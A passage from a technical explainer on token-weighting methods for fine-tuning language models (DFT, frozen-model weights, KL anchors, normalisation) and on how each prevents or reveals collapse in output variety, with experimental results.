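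*PriFT* measured this feedback in LLaMA-2-7B. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the model with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and tracked the probabilities of the answer tokens in 64 held-out examples. Early in training, the correlation between these probabilities and the original ones fell to about 0.8, and the average difference rose to about 0.18. They also sorted the tokens into five equal groups by original probability. The typical probability rose to nearly 1 in the top groups and fell towards zero in the lowest. Ordinary SFT had the same effects, but weaker.

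In the derivation, the most common word in the data ends up with the highest probability, whereas in these measurements the words the model initially rated most likely stayed on top. Both results are possible because DFT's training signal for an unlikely token is roughly proportional to the token's probability. Training can therefore end before a common word that started with almost no probability overtakes the others. Most long passages also occur only once in a training set, so the model's predictions on new text depend on how it generalises, which the derivation leaves out.

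The loss of variety becomes visible when a model gets several attempts at each problem. Wang, Li and colleagues compared DFT with a version that computes the same kind of weight from a frozen copy of the original model. They trained on 100,000 mathematics solutions and tested on five benchmarks with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model and measure | Before training | SFT | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
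| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy | 20.95% | 23.54% | 35.89% | 39.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved at least once | 64.12% | 55.52% | 53.86% | 68.62% |
| Qwen3-8B, average accuracy | 29.87% | 23.22% | 36.36% | 36.65% |
| Qwen3-8B, solved at least once | 66.40% | 55.03% | 57.41% | 63.77% |

DFT raised average accuracy on both models but lowered the share of problems they solved at least once. On Qwen3-8B, frozen weights gave almost the same average accuracy as DFT, and the share of problems solved at least once was 6.4 points higher. Later training with the same reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 3.8 points when it started from DFT and by 7.3 points when it started from frozen weights.

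### Frozen models and anchors

With frozen weights, each outcome's best probability is proportional to its share of the data times its probability under the original model. This prevents collapse, but in the example A gets only 27%, far from its 60% share of the data, because the original model's probabilities count as much as the data.

The frozen model also has to be the original one. Wang, Li and colleagues tried reference models that already had some DFT training. Training on as few as 2,000 examples made the reference clearly less useful, and more training made it worse than using the current model as the reference. A running average of the current model worked better the more slowly it was updated, but never as well as the original.

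*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* gives the frozen model more information. When it computes the weights for a mathematics solution, the frozen model also sees the correct final answer. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a token is then its original probability multiplied by

P(answer | text including this token) / P(answer | text before this token)

If a token has an original probability of 0.2 and raises the chance of reaching the right answer from 0.3 to 0.6, its weight is 0.4. After training on 10,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.73% with these weights, 38.68% with ordinary frozen weights and 35.93% with DFT. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary frozen weights did slightly better, at 48.63% against 47.80%. The method needs an answer or a similar hint for every example. In a test on the 1.5B model where both frozen and continually updated weights used the answer, freezing raised average accuracy by 3.1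 points but the share of problems solved at least once by only 0.8 points. Freezing therefore preserved variety much less clearly than in the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues.

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) instead combines DFT's changing weights with a KL penalty. In the two-word example, a coefficient of 0.1 stops A's probability at 65%. If the original model gives a word nonzero probability, the penalty grows without limit as that word's probability approaches zero, so the word can't disappear.

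Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, tested this in a setting where collapse should do the most damage. In each round, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct repeatedly tries to delete unneeded files without breaking the system and trains on its recent successes, so a loss of variety in one round affects the data for the next. They ran ten rounds from each of three starting datasets.

| Method | Success after round 6 | Outcome |
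|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | All runs stopped by round 8 for lack of successes |
| SFT with a KL anchor | 3.0% | All runs stopped by round 8 for lack of successes |
| DFT | 22.2% | One run stopped; the other two reached 64.0% and 17.5% |
| DFT with a KL anchor (ASFT) | 61.5% | All runs finished, with an average of 92.3% |

DFT had the highest success rate while collecting data in rounds 2 to 4 and then fell back. The data it collected were still useful, because new models trained on them with ASFT reached 66.8% at round 6. The anchor did not help SFT, perhaps because it was too weak there. The anchor's strength relative to the pull of a training token with probability p is 0.1 under SFT and 0.1/p under ASFT, so when p is 0.1 it is ten times as strong under ASFT. ASFT did not always preserve variety. In one run, the model came to use only nine different final scripts for 200 test items. The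 experiment covers one model and one task, so other tasks may favour different methods.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Weights that all vanish or inflate | All the weight on one example | Some bias |
| Cap on each weight | One example with all the weight | All weights at zero, or half of the data discarded | Bias against rare examples that need large weights |
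| KL or entropy penalty on the weights | Zero weights, and concentration if strong enough | Concentration on outliers if τ is too small | A setting to tune |
| Slower weight updates | Sparse weights in two-level training | Weights that barely move | Longer training |
| Weights from a frozen model | Feedback between weights and model | Permanent neglect of what the model did not know | One extra pass over the data |
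| KL anchor to the original model | Feedback that removes alternatives | Slow adaptation if too strong | The original model's full predictions during training |

The bias from normalisation shrinks as data accumulate, but normalisation is not the most precise choice. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare it with subtracting a constant β from each logged reward before weighting and adding it back to the average:

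β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rewardᵢ − β)

where the weights wᵢ have an expected value of 1. They prove that, for large samples, self-normalisation is equivalent to setting β to the policy's true average reward. The best β is the covariance of w and w × reward, divided by the variance of w, and it usually has a different value. The gap can be large when the new policy differs greatly from the old one and is negligible when they are similar. Self-normalisation remains a convenient default for very small samples. The result is about evaluating a fixed policy, so it doesn't show which estimate is safer to train on.

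Caps and penalties work better together than alone. With τ = 1 and a cap of 2/3, the exponential weights for the three losses are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding the cap raises the effective sample size from 1.4 to 2.0, and the penalty keeps some weight on the easiest example, which would get none with the cap alone.

The domain-weighting rule of Li, Zhang and colleagues also has several safeguards. It favours low-loss domains, so it could reinforce itself. To limit this, it uses the inverse square root of the loss, so a domain's loss has to fall to a quarter before its weight doubles relative to the others. The rule smooths the losses over time and keeps all weights equal until the learning rate has finished warming up. It then rescales the weights so that their average over all tokens is 1. With seven tokens of general text for every token of mathematics and twice the weight on mathematics,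 the weights are 0.89 and 1.78. In a run with 30 billion tokens, the ratio of the two weights stayed between about 2 and 3.

Weighting tokens with a frozen model takes less compute than most methods that use held-out gradients. Training takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so one extra pass adds 33% to a single epoch of fine-tuning and 16.7% to two epochs. The weights can be computed in advance and stored as one number per token, whereas an anchor requires the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The main drawback is that a token to which the original model gave a very low probability keeps a tiny weight throughout training, even if it is the medical term that the model is supposed to learn. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore also tested a rule based on a token's rank. It adds up the original probabilities of all tokens no more likely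 than the target and trains on the target, at full weight, only if the total is at least one half. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training uses the first two. This rule raised average accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 36.65% to 39.21%.

Monitoring the weights takes almost no computation, but you can't detect every kind of collapse with a single number. Ivanova and Ablin use the entropy of the weights, whose exponential is another measure of effective sample size. In their digits experiment, the entropy should fall from ln 8,000, or 9.0, to ln 800, or 6.7, as the wrongly labelled images lose their weight. (They give the second value as 0.1 × ln 8,000, or 0.9, which is apparently a mistake because it corresponds to an effective sample size of only 2.5 images.) An entropy far below 6.7 would mean that correctly labelled images are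 losing their weight too.

If the weights are first rescaled to sum to one, neither entropy nor effective sample size shows when they have all shrunk together. The sum of the unscaled weights does show this, and importance weights should average close to 1. The total weight of each class or domain is also worth tracking, because if a rare class has ten of 1,000 examples and all ten get zero weight, the effective sample size can still be 990.

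Collapse is hardest to detect from the effective sample size when the weights are self-reinforcing. If DFT brings the probability of nearly every training token close to 1, the weights become nearly equal and the effective sample size rises towards its maximum, even though the model now gives little probability to alternative tokens. Detecting this requires measuring the model's output, for example the entropy of its predictions or the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts.
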